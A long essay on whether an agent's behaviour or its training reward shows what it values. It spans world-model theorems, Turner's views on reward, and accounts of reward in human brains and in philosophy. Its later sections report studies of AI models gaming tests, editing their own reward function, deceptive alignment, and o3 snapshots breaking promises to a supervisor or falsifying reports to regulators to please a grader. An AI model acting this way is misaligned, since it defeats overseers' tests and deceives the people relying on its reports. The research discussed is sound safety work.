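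The philosopher David Chalmers offers a way to use interpretationism without defending it. He says that a system has a "quasi-desire" if we can interpret its behaviour as showing a desire. Interpretationists define desire itself this way, but Chalmers is only defining a new word and makes no claim about what desires are. The descriptive reading is easiest to defend when put the same way. We can say that the reader quasi-enjoys good novels and leave open whether she enjoys them.

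### When behaviour reveals a model of the world

The lookup table example suggested that flexible behaviour might be evidence about an agent's internal workings. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals, its behaviour determines an approximate model of its environment.

The assumed environment has finitely many states and fixed rules, and the agent can see the current state and get from any state to any other. The agent acts on a goal it is given, which may be a sequence, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between sequences. A goal's depth is the number of steps in its longest sequence. The agent may fall short of the best possible chance of success, but for every goal up to depth n it must achieve at least 1 − δ times that chance, where δ is its failure rate. A world model is an estimate of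 how likely each action is to lead from one state to another.

To see how the proof works, suppose a bookshop has a new novel in stock on 30% of visits, and we want to know whether we can work out this figure from an agent's behaviour. We give the agent a goal it can achieve in either of two ways, by finding a new novel at most r times in 100 visits or by finding one more than r times. It must commit to one of these at the start, in a way we can observe. A good agent commits to "more than 10" if r is 10, and to "at most 50" if r is 50. As we raise r, a perfect agent switches at 30, because that is the median number of successes in 100 visits. We can therefore work out the 30% from its choices, without asking it anything or looking inside it.

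An imperfect agent may switch a little too early or too late. If the true probability is p and our estimate is p̂, Richens and colleagues prove that

|p̂ − p| ≤ √[2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

If p = 0.3, we can estimate it to within about 6.5 percentage points from an agent that does half as well as possible on goals of depth 201, or from one that does only a tenth as well as possible on goals of depth 1,001. The estimate is less precise for rare events, relative to their probability. For an event with a probability of 0.1%, the same calculation gives an error bound of about 0.45 percentage points, over four times the probability itself.

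The result does not hold for agents that care only about the next step. To always pick the action most likely to succeed immediately, an agent must know which action is best, but it need not know how likely that action is to work. Richens and colleagues prove that no procedure can recover the probabilities from an agent that is competent only at such goals.

They also tested their method on agents trained in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's main assumption. The method still recovered the environment with a low average error, and the error shrank as the agents became able to handle deeper goals. Later work has relaxed the assumptions. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) requires competence only on average over a set of diagnostic goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under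 Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that act partly at random or can't see the whole state.

Even an agent with a single goal can carry some information about its surroundings. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) works out how much we learn about an environment from learning which policy is optimal there for a given reward. The answer is n log m bits, where n is now the number of states and m is the number of actions in each. For a town with 1,000 junctions and two exits from each, that is 1,000 bits, far less than a full map would contain.

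So a description of behaviour can imply something about the inside. If a reader could pursue almost any plan we gave her in her town, she would have to carry a great deal of information about the town, however her brain stored it. But the information need not be in a form we would recognise as a map, and she need not use it to plan. Richens and colleagues make this point themselves, and Levine makes it about an earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt on agents that cope with changes in their environment. A lookup table with an entry for every goal and every history would also satisfy the conditions, so Block's machine could contain a world model in this sense and still not think.

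### Do goals leave the same trace?

The theorem has no counterpart for goals. Richens and colleagues compare three problems, each of which uses two of a policy, a goal and a world model to find the third. Planning finds the policy, inverse reinforcement learning finds the goal, and their own method finds the world model, with the experimenter supplying a set of goals. Levine notes that without further assumptions, behaviour alone can't identify both the goal and the world model, because the same behaviour fits many combinations of the two.

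An agent that is badly wrong about how often the shop has new novels will fail at some of the goals we give it, and we can observe the failure. Its model has to match the world, but there is no similar standard for what it wants, so competence requires an accurate model without requiring any particular goal.

Richens and colleagues do describe a version of the theorem that concerns the agent's own beliefs. If we assume that the agent acts nearly as well as possible according to its own model, which may be mistaken, their method recovers that model. An observer who could set Ben enough shopping tasks could find out what he thinks is in the cans. But this version assumes that he has a model, and it still needs his goals as an input.

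The agents in the theorem don't need to remember their goals, because the experimenter supplies the goal again at every step. An agent that pursued a goal for weeks without the experimenter's reminders would need something, inside or outside it, to keep it on course. This could be a representation of the goal, a long list of habits, or a written note. Abel and Ho distinguish the syntax of a goal representation from its semantics, as linguists and logicians do for sentences. We may be able to tell from behaviour which outcomes a goal favours (its semantics), but not in what form, if any, the mind represents it (its syntax).

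Someone competent enough to satisfy the theorem could bring us any novel we named, or throw it into the canal if we asked. We could learn from her behaviour how the town's shops and canals work, but not what she would choose to do on a free evening.

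## Does the reward that trained a system describe what it came to value?

If we can't tell what an agent wants from its abilities, we might be able to tell from its history. An engineer who trained an AI system knows the reward function she used. If it gave 10 points for every good novel, the system may have come to value good novels. Whether it did depends on what reward does during training.

### What a reward does to a network

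A neural network computes its outputs from its inputs using a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In a policy-gradient method, the network is the policy. The simplest method of this kind, called REINFORCE, adjusts the parameters θ after an action as follows:

θ ← θ + α G ∇log π(a|s)

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the network gave to action a in state s, and G is the return that followed. The gradient, ∇log π(a|s), is the direction to move the parameters to make that action more likely. The learning rate α is a small number that keeps the steps short. The return only scales the step, and reverses it when negative.

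Suppose we train a network with a single parameter θ to choose between television, with a return of 2, and the trip to the bookshop, with a return of 9. It picks the bookshop with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). We start at θ = 0, where this probability is 50%, and use a learning rate of 0.1. If the network picks the bookshop, the gradient is 0.5, so θ rises by 0.1 × 9 × 0.5 = 0.45 and the probability rises to 61%. If it picks television, the gradient is −0.5, so θ falls by 0.1 and the probability falls to 47.5%. Because the steps towards the bookshop are larger, the average first step is +0.175, and over many evenings the network drifts towards the bookshop.

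Engineers usually subtract a baseline, such as an estimate of the average return, from each return to make learning steadier. With a baseline of 5.5, the trip counts as 3.5 and television as −3.5, and θ rises by 0.175 whichever the network picks. The average step hasn't changed, but choosing television now makes the network less likely to choose it again, even though its reward is still positive.

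After enough evenings, the network almost always picks the bookshop. All that remains of its training is the value of θ, which doesn't contain the returns of 9 and 2 or anything about novels. Returns of 90 and 20 with a learning rate of 0.01 would have produced the same θ. A large network has room for a representation of reward, but the update doesn't require one. The update formula is the same whether the network chose its action out of habit, because it wanted a novel, or because it predicted a high score.

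### Turner's three claims

Alex Turner's 2022 essay on reward builds on this mechanism. It makes three claims, and one can accept some of them without the others.

One claim is that reward is not by definition what a trained agent pursues. When textbooks describe reinforcement learning as learning to maximise a numerical signal, they are describing the learning algorithm, which searches for a policy with a high return. The policy it finds may have some other aim, or none. Our one-parameter network gets nearly the highest possible return without aiming at anything. Turner admits that he wrote a doctorate on the theory of reinforcement learning while believing that the textbook description meant trained agents aim at reward.

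Turner also claims that, in realistic settings, reward functions don't represent goals. A utility function ranks outcomes by how good they are, whereas he thinks of a reward function as a schedule for strengthening some behaviours and weakening others. His most prominent example is reward shaping, in which an engineer gives extra reward for certain steps to speed up learning, without thinking those steps are good in themselves. The right kind of shaping leaves the best policy unchanged.

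An engineer can still use a reward function to describe what she wants, as long as her preferences satisfy the axioms of Bowling and colleagues. Turner's argument shows that the same function also shapes the system during training, and that describing her preferences accurately does not guarantee that the trained system will share them.

Third, he predicts that agents trained by reinforcement learning will not primarily seek the reward signal. He calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting the reward. If the task is to eat pizza, a reward optimizer would skip the pizza and take the reward. An agent could meet this definition without representing reward explicitly.

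### Pizza, rubbish and evolution

Turner's main argument for the prediction uses the example of someone who eats pizza with friends after work. The taste triggers reward in her brain, which strengthens the thoughts that led her there, such as that seeing her friends would be fun and that the pizza shop was nearby. Those thoughts are about friends and pizza, so she becomes more inclined to seek them out. If she had gone because she expected pizza to activate her reward circuitry, her brain would have strengthened that thought instead, and she might gradually have come to care about reward.

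The argument works best if training mostly strengthens what is already there. Turner revised the essay within months to allow that reward can also build new patterns of thought. He also thinks most people would choose pleasure without pizza over pizza without pleasure, unless they were very hungry. He takes this as a sign that experience itself motivates people, though only weakly, and he counts human reward-seeking as the best evidence against his prediction.

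An agent that already cares about something else may also avoid becoming a reward-seeker. Suppose a person trains a robot to pick up rubbish by pressing a button that delivers reward, and the robot later works out what the button does. If the robot cares about picking up rubbish, it can foresee that if it pressed the button, it would be training itself to press the button instead of picking up rubbish, so it has a reason not to.

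*Reward Function Design* gives a human parallel. Many people refuse to try a highly addictive drug. Their brains would reward them for taking it, but their learned value function assigns the plan a low value, and they act on that. Some people with an opioid addiction take naltrexone, which blocks the drug's effects, in effect editing their reward function to match their values. This shows that an agent can protect values other than reward once it has them, but not that it will acquire them first.

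Turner argues that training that selects for reward need not produce agents that want reward, just as natural selection favoured organisms with high inclusive genetic fitness (roughly, success in spreading copies of their genes) but did not produce organisms that pursue genetic fitness. Hubinger and colleagues had made the same comparison in 2019, with the example of people who decide not to have children. They warned that the analogy wouldn't stand up to intense scrutiny, and offered it as an illustration and, to some extent, an existence proof.

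The example of human evolution is enough to refute the rule that selecting for something always produces a mind that pursues it, but it is much weaker evidence about how often the rule fails. One reason is that our ancestors could hardly have aimed to spread their genes before anyone had the concept of a gene, whereas an AI system that has read about reinforcement learning has the concept of reward before its training on rewards begins.

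Turner has another reply that doesn't depend on evolution. Selecting for reward selects equally for anything that always accompanies it. In the mazes where every door is red, an agent gets the same score whether it wants reward, doors or red things. At least one real agent, trained to fetch a coin in a video game, learned to run to the right instead.

### A loss function for good novels

In a later post, Turner imagines someone who says she has written a loss function perfectly aligned with the goal of writing good novels, and he asks what her claim should lead us to expect. (A loss is a score that training is meant to lower, so it works like a reward with the sign reversed.) He finds four things people mean by "loss": the code that runs during training, the idealised function that theorems are about, a representation of a goal, and something an agent wants to minimise.

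Suppose the score comes from a panel of readers. The claim could then mean at least three things:

- The panel gives good novels better scores than bad ones.
- The text with the best possible score would be a good novel.
- A model trained on the panel's scores would come to care about writing good novels.

The panel might judge ordinary manuscripts well and still give its highest score to a book that flatters each member by name. Even training on a flawless panel's scores might produce a model that imitates recent prize-winners, if imitating them always scored well in training. Turner would therefore stop calling loss functions "aligned". He would rather we say how we want the model to think and act, and why we expect the training to have that effect.

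This is good advice, but the first meaning is still useful. If the panel prefers bad novels, the engineer can discover and fix that before she trains anything.

### Systems that calculate expected reward

Turner's essay covers policy-gradient methods that don't plan with a model of the world. Other systems calculate expected reward as they act. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, looked ahead through possible moves and favoured those that led to positions it would probably win. A win had a reward of 1 and a loss −1, so it chose its moves by expected reward. But it could only consider moves in Go, so it never had to choose between winning and getting the reward for a win.

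Planners also tend to judge complex plans with a learned value function. *Reward Function Design* explains that this function's estimates may be poor for plans unlike anything the agent has tried. The reward function can correct those estimates only after the agent has carried out the plan, which is too late if the plan was to edit the reward function.

Even a policy-gradient method can produce a network that tracks reward. Suppose the left of two levers gives a reward of 1 and the right gives nothing. A network without memory learns to pull the left lever, and if we stop training it and swap the rewards, it will keep pulling the left one. Now suppose we train a network that has a memory and can see its past rewards, and we swap the rewards from time to time. Once it has learned, if we freeze its parameters and swap the rewards again, it will pull the wrong lever a few times, get nothing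 and switch, because reward is now part of the information it acts on. Coding systems that can run tests and read the results are in a similar position.

Some theorems guarantee that a learning algorithm will find the best policy for its reward function, but they typically require the agent to keep trying every action in every state. Turner remarks that if people met this condition, we would all eventually end up on the other side of the world if there were an extremely rewarding drug there. Real agents can't explore like this, and one that tried would soon destroy itself. The theorems also only concern behaviour, and a lookup table could contain the best policy without wanting anything.

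Some of the disagreement is about words. Hubinger and colleagues had already separated the training objective from the learned one, and two of them told Turner that their paper contained his central idea. He objected that they still called reward an "objective", which he thinks encourages people to look for it in the trained system. He later accepted that some researchers had understood the point before he made it.

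### When the grader makes mistakes

Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center, disagrees more substantially with Turner. He doubts that Turner's remarks about exploration explain why an agent would learn to want the completed task instead of the reward, unless the two matched perfectly in the situations it explored. He considers that a very strong assumption. The remarks may still explain why an agent never finds the distant drug.

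Suppose we train a coding model on 100 tasks and grade it with automatic tests, but the tests for five of the tasks reject correct code. A model that always writes correct code scores 95, while one that works out what the tests check and writes code to pass them scores 100. The five faulty tasks therefore push the network towards paying attention to the tests. If all the tests were right, both models would score 100 and the scores would favour neither.

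Christiano also defends predicting a system's behaviour by asking what would get a low loss. Given enough time, training tends to correct behaviour with a high loss. If a system has done well in a wide range of environments, we have some reason to expect it to do well in others. His example is GPT-3, an early language model trained to predict the next word of a text. We can guess its output by asking what the best prediction would be for something with its knowledge and reasoning ability. He says this usually works well, and challenges Turner to show that thinking about how reward shapes a network leads to better predictions.

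That demand is fair, but a low training loss doesn't help us predict what a system will do when several aims would have produced it, as in the maze with the blue door.

In *Reward Function Design*, Steven Byrnes calls a reward function "behaviorist" if it depends only on an agent's visible behavior and the state of the world. He thinks almost all reward functions in the literature are behaviorist. Suppose an engineer deducts 10 points whenever she catches an agent stealing. An agent that steals without getting caught loses no points, just like one that never steals. Byrnes expects capable agents to learn to avoid getting caught.

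Byrnes proposes instead that the reward depend partly on what the agent is thinking, as he believes human social instincts do. An engineer could then penalise the plan to steal even if the theft would have gone unnoticed. But she would have to read the plan in the network, and Byrnes doesn't claim to know how to design such a reward.

### Different motives, same score

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris's "behavioral selection model" predicts an AI system's motives by identifying which ones would lead to behaviour that training reinforces. Several motives usually meet this test. *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up post, says that similar or even identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes in use, depending on what motivated it.

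The table shows how four versions of a novel-writing model trained on the panel's scores might act if the panel's taste changed or the panel left, before any further training.

| What it is after | In training | If it learns that the panel now rewards flattery | If nobody is scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good novels | Good novels | Good novels | Good novels |
| A high score | Good novels | Flattery | Hard to say |
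| Power later on, for which it must first score well | Good novels | Flattery | Whatever helps it gain power |
| Nothing, but it has habits that scored well | Good novels | Good novels | Good novels, if its habits still suit the situation |

The training reward is a good description of what the first model values and a poor one of what the third values. The third is an example of what Hubinger and colleagues call deceptive alignment, in which a system understands its training objective and pursues it only as a means to another goal.

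Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* explains why people take the second possibility seriously. A high score is a simple goal, and a model that pursues it for its own sake doesn't have to reason about how scoring well will serve some further purpose. The post argues that the same considerations make several related motives plausible, so they don't single out reward-seeking. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* concedes that the approach leaves out reflection. A system that thinks about its own motives may change them in ways that its training scores don't reveal.

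### What Turner changed his mind about

By 2025, language models often got high scores by cheating, for example by writing code that returned the answers the tests expected without solving the problem. People asked Turner whether this meant that reward was the optimization target after all. He answered that "reward hacking" refers to two different things. In specification gaming, a system finds an unintended way to produce outputs that score well. In reward optimization, it tries to increase the reward signal for its own sake, for instance by overwriting the code that computes it. He thinks nearly all the cheating observed so far is specification gaming, which his essay was not about.

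The distinction is clear in principle but hard to apply. Turner also counts a system as optimizing reward if it chooses ordinary actions because they will be rewarded, and a model that cheats on tests might be doing that. He agrees that we can't tell from the cheating alone. A model's written reasoning is ambiguous too. If it writes that it should do something to get a higher reward, it may want reward or something that reward would help it get. It may also be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or repeating how people write about AI.

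On tampering with the reward signal, Turner cites a 2024 experiment by Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic. They trained a Claude model on a series of tasks that it could game in increasingly serious ways, then gave it a chance to edit its own reward function. It did so in well under 1% of trials. This fits Turner's prediction, but it is weak evidence about the far more capable models trained since.

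Turner has withdrawn one argument. In 2022 he thought reward-seeking was very unlikely to become an agent's main motive, because an agent early in training would have no thoughts about reward to reinforce. Similarly, people come to love their friends long before they learn about the brain's reward system. But language models read about reward before their reinforcement learning starts. They also read that clever AI systems pursue reward, and a model that regards itself as a clever AI system may do the same. Turner now thinks reward optimization is more likely, though he still doesn't expect it to arise spontaneously from ordinary training.

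He has said that he would be proved wrong by a credible published demonstration of a system that, in a variety of tasks, chooses reward without the task over the task without reward more than 70% of the time. The behaviour would have to come from standard training, without instructions or demonstrations that encourage it, and the system would have to try to influence the reward signal itself. Disproving his second prediction would also require evidence that the system isn't imitating what it has read about badly behaved AI, for example by reproducing the result in a model that had never read about AI.

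The condition about influencing the signal makes the first prediction harder to falsify than the claim it is meant to test. Turner's definition of a reward optimizer doesn't require tampering, so a system that always did whatever its grader preferred, regardless of the task, would meet the definition without influencing the signal.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Turner called for more careful tests of what AI systems primarily pursue. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) describe one, developed at Apollo Research and OpenAI, in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader (whatever process scores or monitors it) and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. Changing that belief should therefore change a reward-seeking model's behaviour.

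In one of the researchers' transcripts, a model decides to side with users because it thinks graders will reward it for doing so. The researchers could have put the grader's preferences in the prompt, but a capable model may recognise this as a test. They instead trained the model further on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, that presented those preferences as fact. The documents never showed an AI system acting on the preferences, so the model had no such behaviour to copy.

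The researchers' first attempts failed because a model that learns the grader likes a certain style of code may infer that users like it too, and adopt the style for their sake. So they taught two copies of the model that the grader and OpenAI's leadership prefer different quotation marks in code. One copy learned that the grader prefers single marks and the leadership prefers double ones, and the other learned the reverse. Python, the programming language in these tests, treats both kinds the same way, so neither choice makes the code better. If each copy uses the marks it believes the grader prefers, the model is putting the grader's preference ahead of the leadership's.

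To check the method, the researchers trained one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership, then tried to tell from their behaviour which was which. This worked in most cases, but the model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four sets of tasks. The researchers attribute this to weak training, and note that the model leaned more towards users than the original model did.

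They then examined four snapshots from the reinforcement learning that produced OpenAI's o3 model, all without safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the models sided more strongly with the grader as training went on, whether its rival was users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. The results changed much less when the documents set two of these rivals against each other. The trend toward the grader was strong in two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed in the other two.

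The most worrying result comes from a test of honesty, in which a model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain editing tool and then choose between keeping its promise and completing a coding task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Snapshot | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task and leadership wants honesty | Believes the reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
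| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Compared with the second belief, the first roughly doubles the odds of a broken promise for the early snapshot and multiplies them by about 68 for the late one. The late model also broke its promise close to 87% of the time before it read any of the documents, so the belief that honesty is rewarded made the difference. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report to regulators, showed the same pattern.

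Training that rewards cheating seems to strengthen the tendency. Højmark and colleagues tested two models that had learned to edit the tests when Redwood Research trained them on programming tasks. In one comparison of coding styles, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for a version of Kimi K2.5.

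These results don't meet Turner's conditions. The late o3 snapshot didn't try to alter its reward signal, and when it broke its promise, it did so to complete the task. A closer match is a transcript in which a user asks for an odd number, the model sees a note that the grader rewards even numbers, and it gives an even number. But the researchers selected that transcript as an illustration. In tests designed to bring out this sort of behaviour, two of the o3 snapshots chose their final action to satisfy the grader in 39–42% of cases, well below 70%.

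The evidence also comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks. Højmark and colleagues can't rule out that the invented documents affected more than the beliefs they were meant to change, and their method doesn't distinguish a model that wants reward for its own sake from one that wants it as a means to something else. Still, the honesty result is hard to reconcile with the view that these models had simply learned to value the tasks they were trained on.

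There is also some evidence from inside a newer model, Claude Fable 5. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that it has distinct representations for training environments that are easy and hard to game. When researchers suppressed the model's representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell. A policy-gradient update doesn't require a network to represent its grader, but this network apparently did, and used the representation.

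Even if the late o3 snapshot is a reward-seeker, its training reward need not describe what it values. The copies that learned opposite things about the grader made opposite choices, though they had the same training reward. It is more accurate to say that the model values whatever the grader rewards, but this tells us what it will do only if we also know what it believes about the grader. A novelist with this value would write good novels for a panel that rewarded them and flattery for a panel that rewarded flattery. The reward for good novels would be a much closer description of a model that had come to care about good novels, and that model might not care about its score at all.

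## What in a human mind could the reward function be?

An engineer can read a system's reward function in its training code, but nobody wrote one for people. On the realist reading, "I enjoy good novels" is true only if something in the speaker's head acts as a reward function and scores good novels highly. The best-known evidence that people have such a function comes from research on how brains learn to predict reward.

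### Learning from surprise

Temporal-difference learning is a way to improve a prediction before the outcome is known. In *The Evaluative Mind*, the philosopher Julia Haas (2023) explains it with the example of a weather forecaster. On Monday he gives a 90% chance of rain on Saturday, and on Tuesday he lowers this to 60%. Tuesday's forecast suggests that Monday's was too high, so he can give a lower figure the next time conditions look like Monday's, without waiting to see whether it rains on Saturday.

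An agent can correct its value function in the same way. When it moves from state s to state s′ and receives a reward r, it calculates an error, δ, and uses it to adjust the value of s:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

V(s) ← V(s) + αδ

The error is what the agent got, plus what it now expects, minus what it expected before. The learning rate α sets how far each error moves the estimate. Suppose the reader starts with values of 0 for being at home and being in the bookshop. Her discount factor is 0.9 and her learning rate is 0.5. A novel has a reward of 10, and she goes to the shop every evening.

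| Evening | Error on reaching the shop | New value of being at home | Error on reading the novel | New value of being in the shop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 2.25 | 5 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 8.75 |
| After many evenings | 0 | 9 | 0 | 10 |

The novel surprises her less each time, and she comes to expect it when she visits the shop. If the shop then sells out of novels one evening, she gets a reward of 0 when she expected 10, so the error is 0 − 10 = −10.

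In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague showed that the activity of dopamine neurons resembles this error. When a monkey received juice unexpectedly, the neurons fired in a burst. Once a signal such as a light reliably came before the juice, they fired at the signal instead of the juice. If the juice then didn't come, the neurons fired less at the moment it was due. Haas describes this finding as the foundation of the hypothesis that dopamine delivers a reward prediction error to the rest of the brain. Some researchers disagree about what dopamine does. Berridge and Robinson, for example, think it produces "wanting".

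Even if the hypothesis is right, we can't tell from these neurons what the reader finds rewarding. A novel she fully expected produces an error of 0, though she may enjoy it as much as ever. Wiewiora's result also implies that learners with different rewards can make identical updates if their initial expectations compensate for the difference, so we couldn't tell from even a perfect recording of her errors whether she enjoys novels or bookshops. To know that, we would have to find what supplies r.

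In *Where does value come from?*, the psychologists Juechems and Summerfield call the difficulty of identifying a reward function in the human mind the "reward paradox". In a video game the program awards the points, but nothing in the world awards points for an apple. The taste of the apple is just another sensation, and the brain has to work out that it is good. De Font-Reaulx adds that we expect reward to be simple enough for an innate signal to carry, because it has to drive learning, but also to be what the person is ultimately trying to achieve. It is hard to find anything in us that meets both expectations.

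### Food, sex and harm

Reward could be a signal that a few stimuli trigger innately, a view de Font-Reaulx calls nativism. Rich food and sex trigger positive signals, and injury triggers a negative one. Other things, such as a $20 bill, acquire value by predicting these signals. Nativism suits temporal-difference learning, in which the reward r is a fixed response to the world and only the value V changes. We also know part of the mechanism. Juechems and Summerfield note that the hypothalamus, a brain region that monitors hunger and fatigue, sends signals to dopamine neurons.

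Novels don't feed anyone, so on a strict version of nativism, reading them can have a high value but no reward of its own. On that view "enjoy" describes reward, so "I enjoy good novels" would be false of everybody, however much they read. De Font-Reaulx makes the same complaint about science and love, which nativism treats as ways to get innate signals.

A nativist can respond by adding curiosity to the list. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, argue that evolution probably made exploration, play and discovery pleasant in themselves because they helped our ancestors to reproduce. They cite evidence that animals don't learn to explore by associating exploration with food or other biological needs. If curiosity is innately rewarding, a good novel can be rewarding because it satisfies curiosity, and the sentence is true as a loose way of saying that the reader enjoys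 finding out what happens.

The other main objection is that, if reward is the signal, the best possible life would consist of pressing a button that produces as much of it as possible. De Font-Reaulx observes that we treat behaviour of this kind, such as compulsive scrolling through bad news, as pathological and can resist it on reflection. A compulsive reader who wishes she could stop also seems to see her behaviour as a problem.

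The nativist could reply with Turner's argument about trained AI systems, that a mind need not pursue the signal that trains it. Innate rewards might have trained the reader to care about novels without making her care about the rewards. But then her reward function explains how she came to love novels and no longer describes what she loves, so it meets the first of de Font-Reaulx's demands but not the second.

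The psychiatrist George Ainslie (2024) doubts that reward is as rigid as nativism requires. He thinks the reward process is more plastic than researchers generally recognise, and that addictions are rewarding in the same way as sensible choices and differ only in timing. If he is right, an innate list of rewards won't distinguish the compulsive reader's serial from a good novel.

### Why evolution might reward a means

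Nativists usually assume that innate rewards track what helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. Singh and colleagues tested what sort of reward function we should expect evolution to favour. They defined the optimal reward function as the one that gives a particular learner the highest expected fitness across the environments it may be born into.

In one simulation, an agent lives on a 6 × 6 grid that walls divide into four rooms. Food is in one corner and water in another, and these corners change between lifetimes. Eating relieves the agent's hunger for one step, and each step without hunger adds a point of fitness. Drinking adds no fitness, but a thirsty agent can't eat. After a drink, thirst returns with a probability of 10% at each step. The agent learns by trial and error over a lifetime of 75,000 steps.

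The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions and measured how much fitness each one produced. This was the best:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The agent is hungry for nearly all its life, so the top row matters most. That row penalises thirst by 0.04, although thirst has no direct effect on fitness. Every reward function that beat the best one based only on fitness also penalised thirst.

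With unlimited time, this kind of learner would find the best policy even if its only reward were fitness. But its life is short, and it benefits from a drink only after it has walked to the food. With a small penalty for thirst, the agent learns at once that drinking was a good idea. If the reward for being free of thirst is too large, the agent keeps drinking and eats too little. Marklund and colleagues showed that an agent can do as badly as possible when someone mistakes a means for an end, but here it helps to treat relief from thirst as an end, provided the reward for it is small.

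Something can be a means to fitness and still be an end for the animal. Even if stories helped our ancestors only by teaching them about other people, a descendant might enjoy stories for their own sake. This considerably weakens the objection that nativism makes a love of novels merely instrumental.

*Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024) describes a simulation in which reward functions evolve through birth and death, with no experimenter searching for the best one. Rewards for less important foods were less stable than rewards for normal food, and the rewards stopped evolving when food was too plentiful. The simulation doesn't show that anyone has an innate reward for stories, but if human rewards evolved in a similar way, we should expect innate rewards for anything as marginal to survival as fiction to be rather haphazard.

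### Reward as progress towards a goal

Juechems and Summerfield agree that hunger and thirst have dedicated innate machinery, but they doubt this machinery can explain why someone runs a race or trains as a lawyer. They also point out that the value of a hamburger depends on more than hunger. It is worth less to someone who is nervous about an exam, and less still to a committed vegetarian. A modeller can treat hunger as part of the agent's environment, but it is odd to treat a moral conviction that way.

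Their proposal extends an old theory of bodily needs. The body has setpoints for things like temperature and hydration, and an animal acts to reduce its distance from them. They suggest that people also acquire setpoints for cognitive goals, such as financial security or professional status. If d is the distance between someone's current state and her setpoints, then

reward = d(before) − d(after)

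Suppose a reader aims to read four novels and spend five evenings with friends each month, and has so far managed one of each. She is three novels and four evenings short, so her distance from her setpoint is √(3² + 4²) = 5. Another novel would reduce it to √(2² + 4²) ≈ 4.47, a reward of 0.53. An evening with friends would reduce it to √(3² + 3²) ≈ 4.24, a reward of 0.76, so she should see her friends. If she had already met her goal for friends, the novel would be worth 1. If she had met both goals, another novel would take her past her setpoint and be worth −1.

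There is some evidence for setpoints outside the body. Taxi drivers often work until they have earned a fixed amount and then go home, even on days when customers are plentiful. In an experiment by Juechems and colleagues, people stocked a virtual zoo with lions and elephants and were paid according to how many they had of whichever animal was scarcer. Activity in one part of the prefrontal cortex tracked how far each choice reduced the imbalance, regardless of the total number of animals. Juechems and Summerfield call this preliminary evidence, because the experiment converted both animals into money. Balancing the zoo was also the way to earn the most money, so the choices themselves aren't evidence for setpoints over ordinary reward.

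On this view, "I enjoy good novels" would mean that reading one brings the speaker closer to a goal. As an account of enjoyment, this gives the wrong answer for both the dutiful reader and the snob. The dutiful reader has set herself a classic a month and makes progress with each one, but she is bored. The snob is enjoying her romance, though it advances none of her goals. Its proponents allow for cases like the snob's, accepting that people do some things purely for pleasure, such as taking another bite of dessert when full or lingering at a party, and that animals keep eating after an experimenter has put food directly into their stomachs.

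A deeper problem is where the goals come from. In standard reinforcement learning, an agent picks a goal because reaching it will bring reward. If reward is progress towards a goal, that explanation is circular, as Juechems and Summerfield acknowledge. They suggest that some goals begin as means to simpler ones and that others come from friends or advertising, but they admit they do not know how people compute their goals. De Font-Reaulx treats this circularity as an objection, because acquiring a goal looks like a kind of learning, and learning needs some standard of success, which a final goal was supposed to provide. He also doubts that wanting to prove a famous mathematical conjecture could play the same role in the mind as a taste for calories.

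### How a football team becomes rewarding

The philosopher Timothy Schroeder defined desire in a way that doesn't depend on whether a reward is innate or acquired. According to his reward theory of desire, set out in *Three Faces of Desire* (2004), a person wants something for its own sake when their representation of it drives the reward system. A mother wants her son to be happy if representing him as happy tends to produce the reward signal from which her brain learns. The three faces are motivation, pleasure and reward. Desires usually move us to act and please us when satisfied, but on Schroeder's account their link to reward is what makes them desires.

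Aronowitz describes a cruder alternative, the "simple reward theory", which shows why the representation matters. It holds that to value something is to experience reward when it is present or when one takes part in states connected with it. If our reader always has a cup of tea with her novel, this theory doesn't determine which of the two she values, because both are present when she experiences reward. On Schroeder's theory, the answer depends on whether the thought of the novel or the thought of the tea drives the signal. His theory also allows for the mother caring about a son who lives abroad.

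This is the most precise version of the realist reading. "I want to read good novels for their own sake" is true if the speaker's representation of herself reading one drives her reward system, which a neuroscientist could in principle check. The most obvious difficulty is that someone might lose the ability to learn from reward but keep her habits, plans and feelings. If an illness did this to the reader, she would still set out for the bookshop and be disappointed to find it closed. Yet if her reward signal is gone, Schroeder's theory implies that she no longer wants anything, which is hard to believe. The theory also defines only wanting, so it needs a separate account of pleasure to cover "I enjoy good novels".

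It also leaves open how the thought of a novel comes to drive the reward system. The philosopher and psychiatrist Chandra Sripada suggests an answer in *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, using the example of a fan of the Detroit Lions, an American football team. The fan was born ready to respond to certain things, such as displays of athleticism and the company of his father and friends, but not to the Lions. These innate responses are the basis for a process Sripada calls reward attachment, through which the team itself becomes a "reward object". From then on, the team's fortunes produce reward signals directly.

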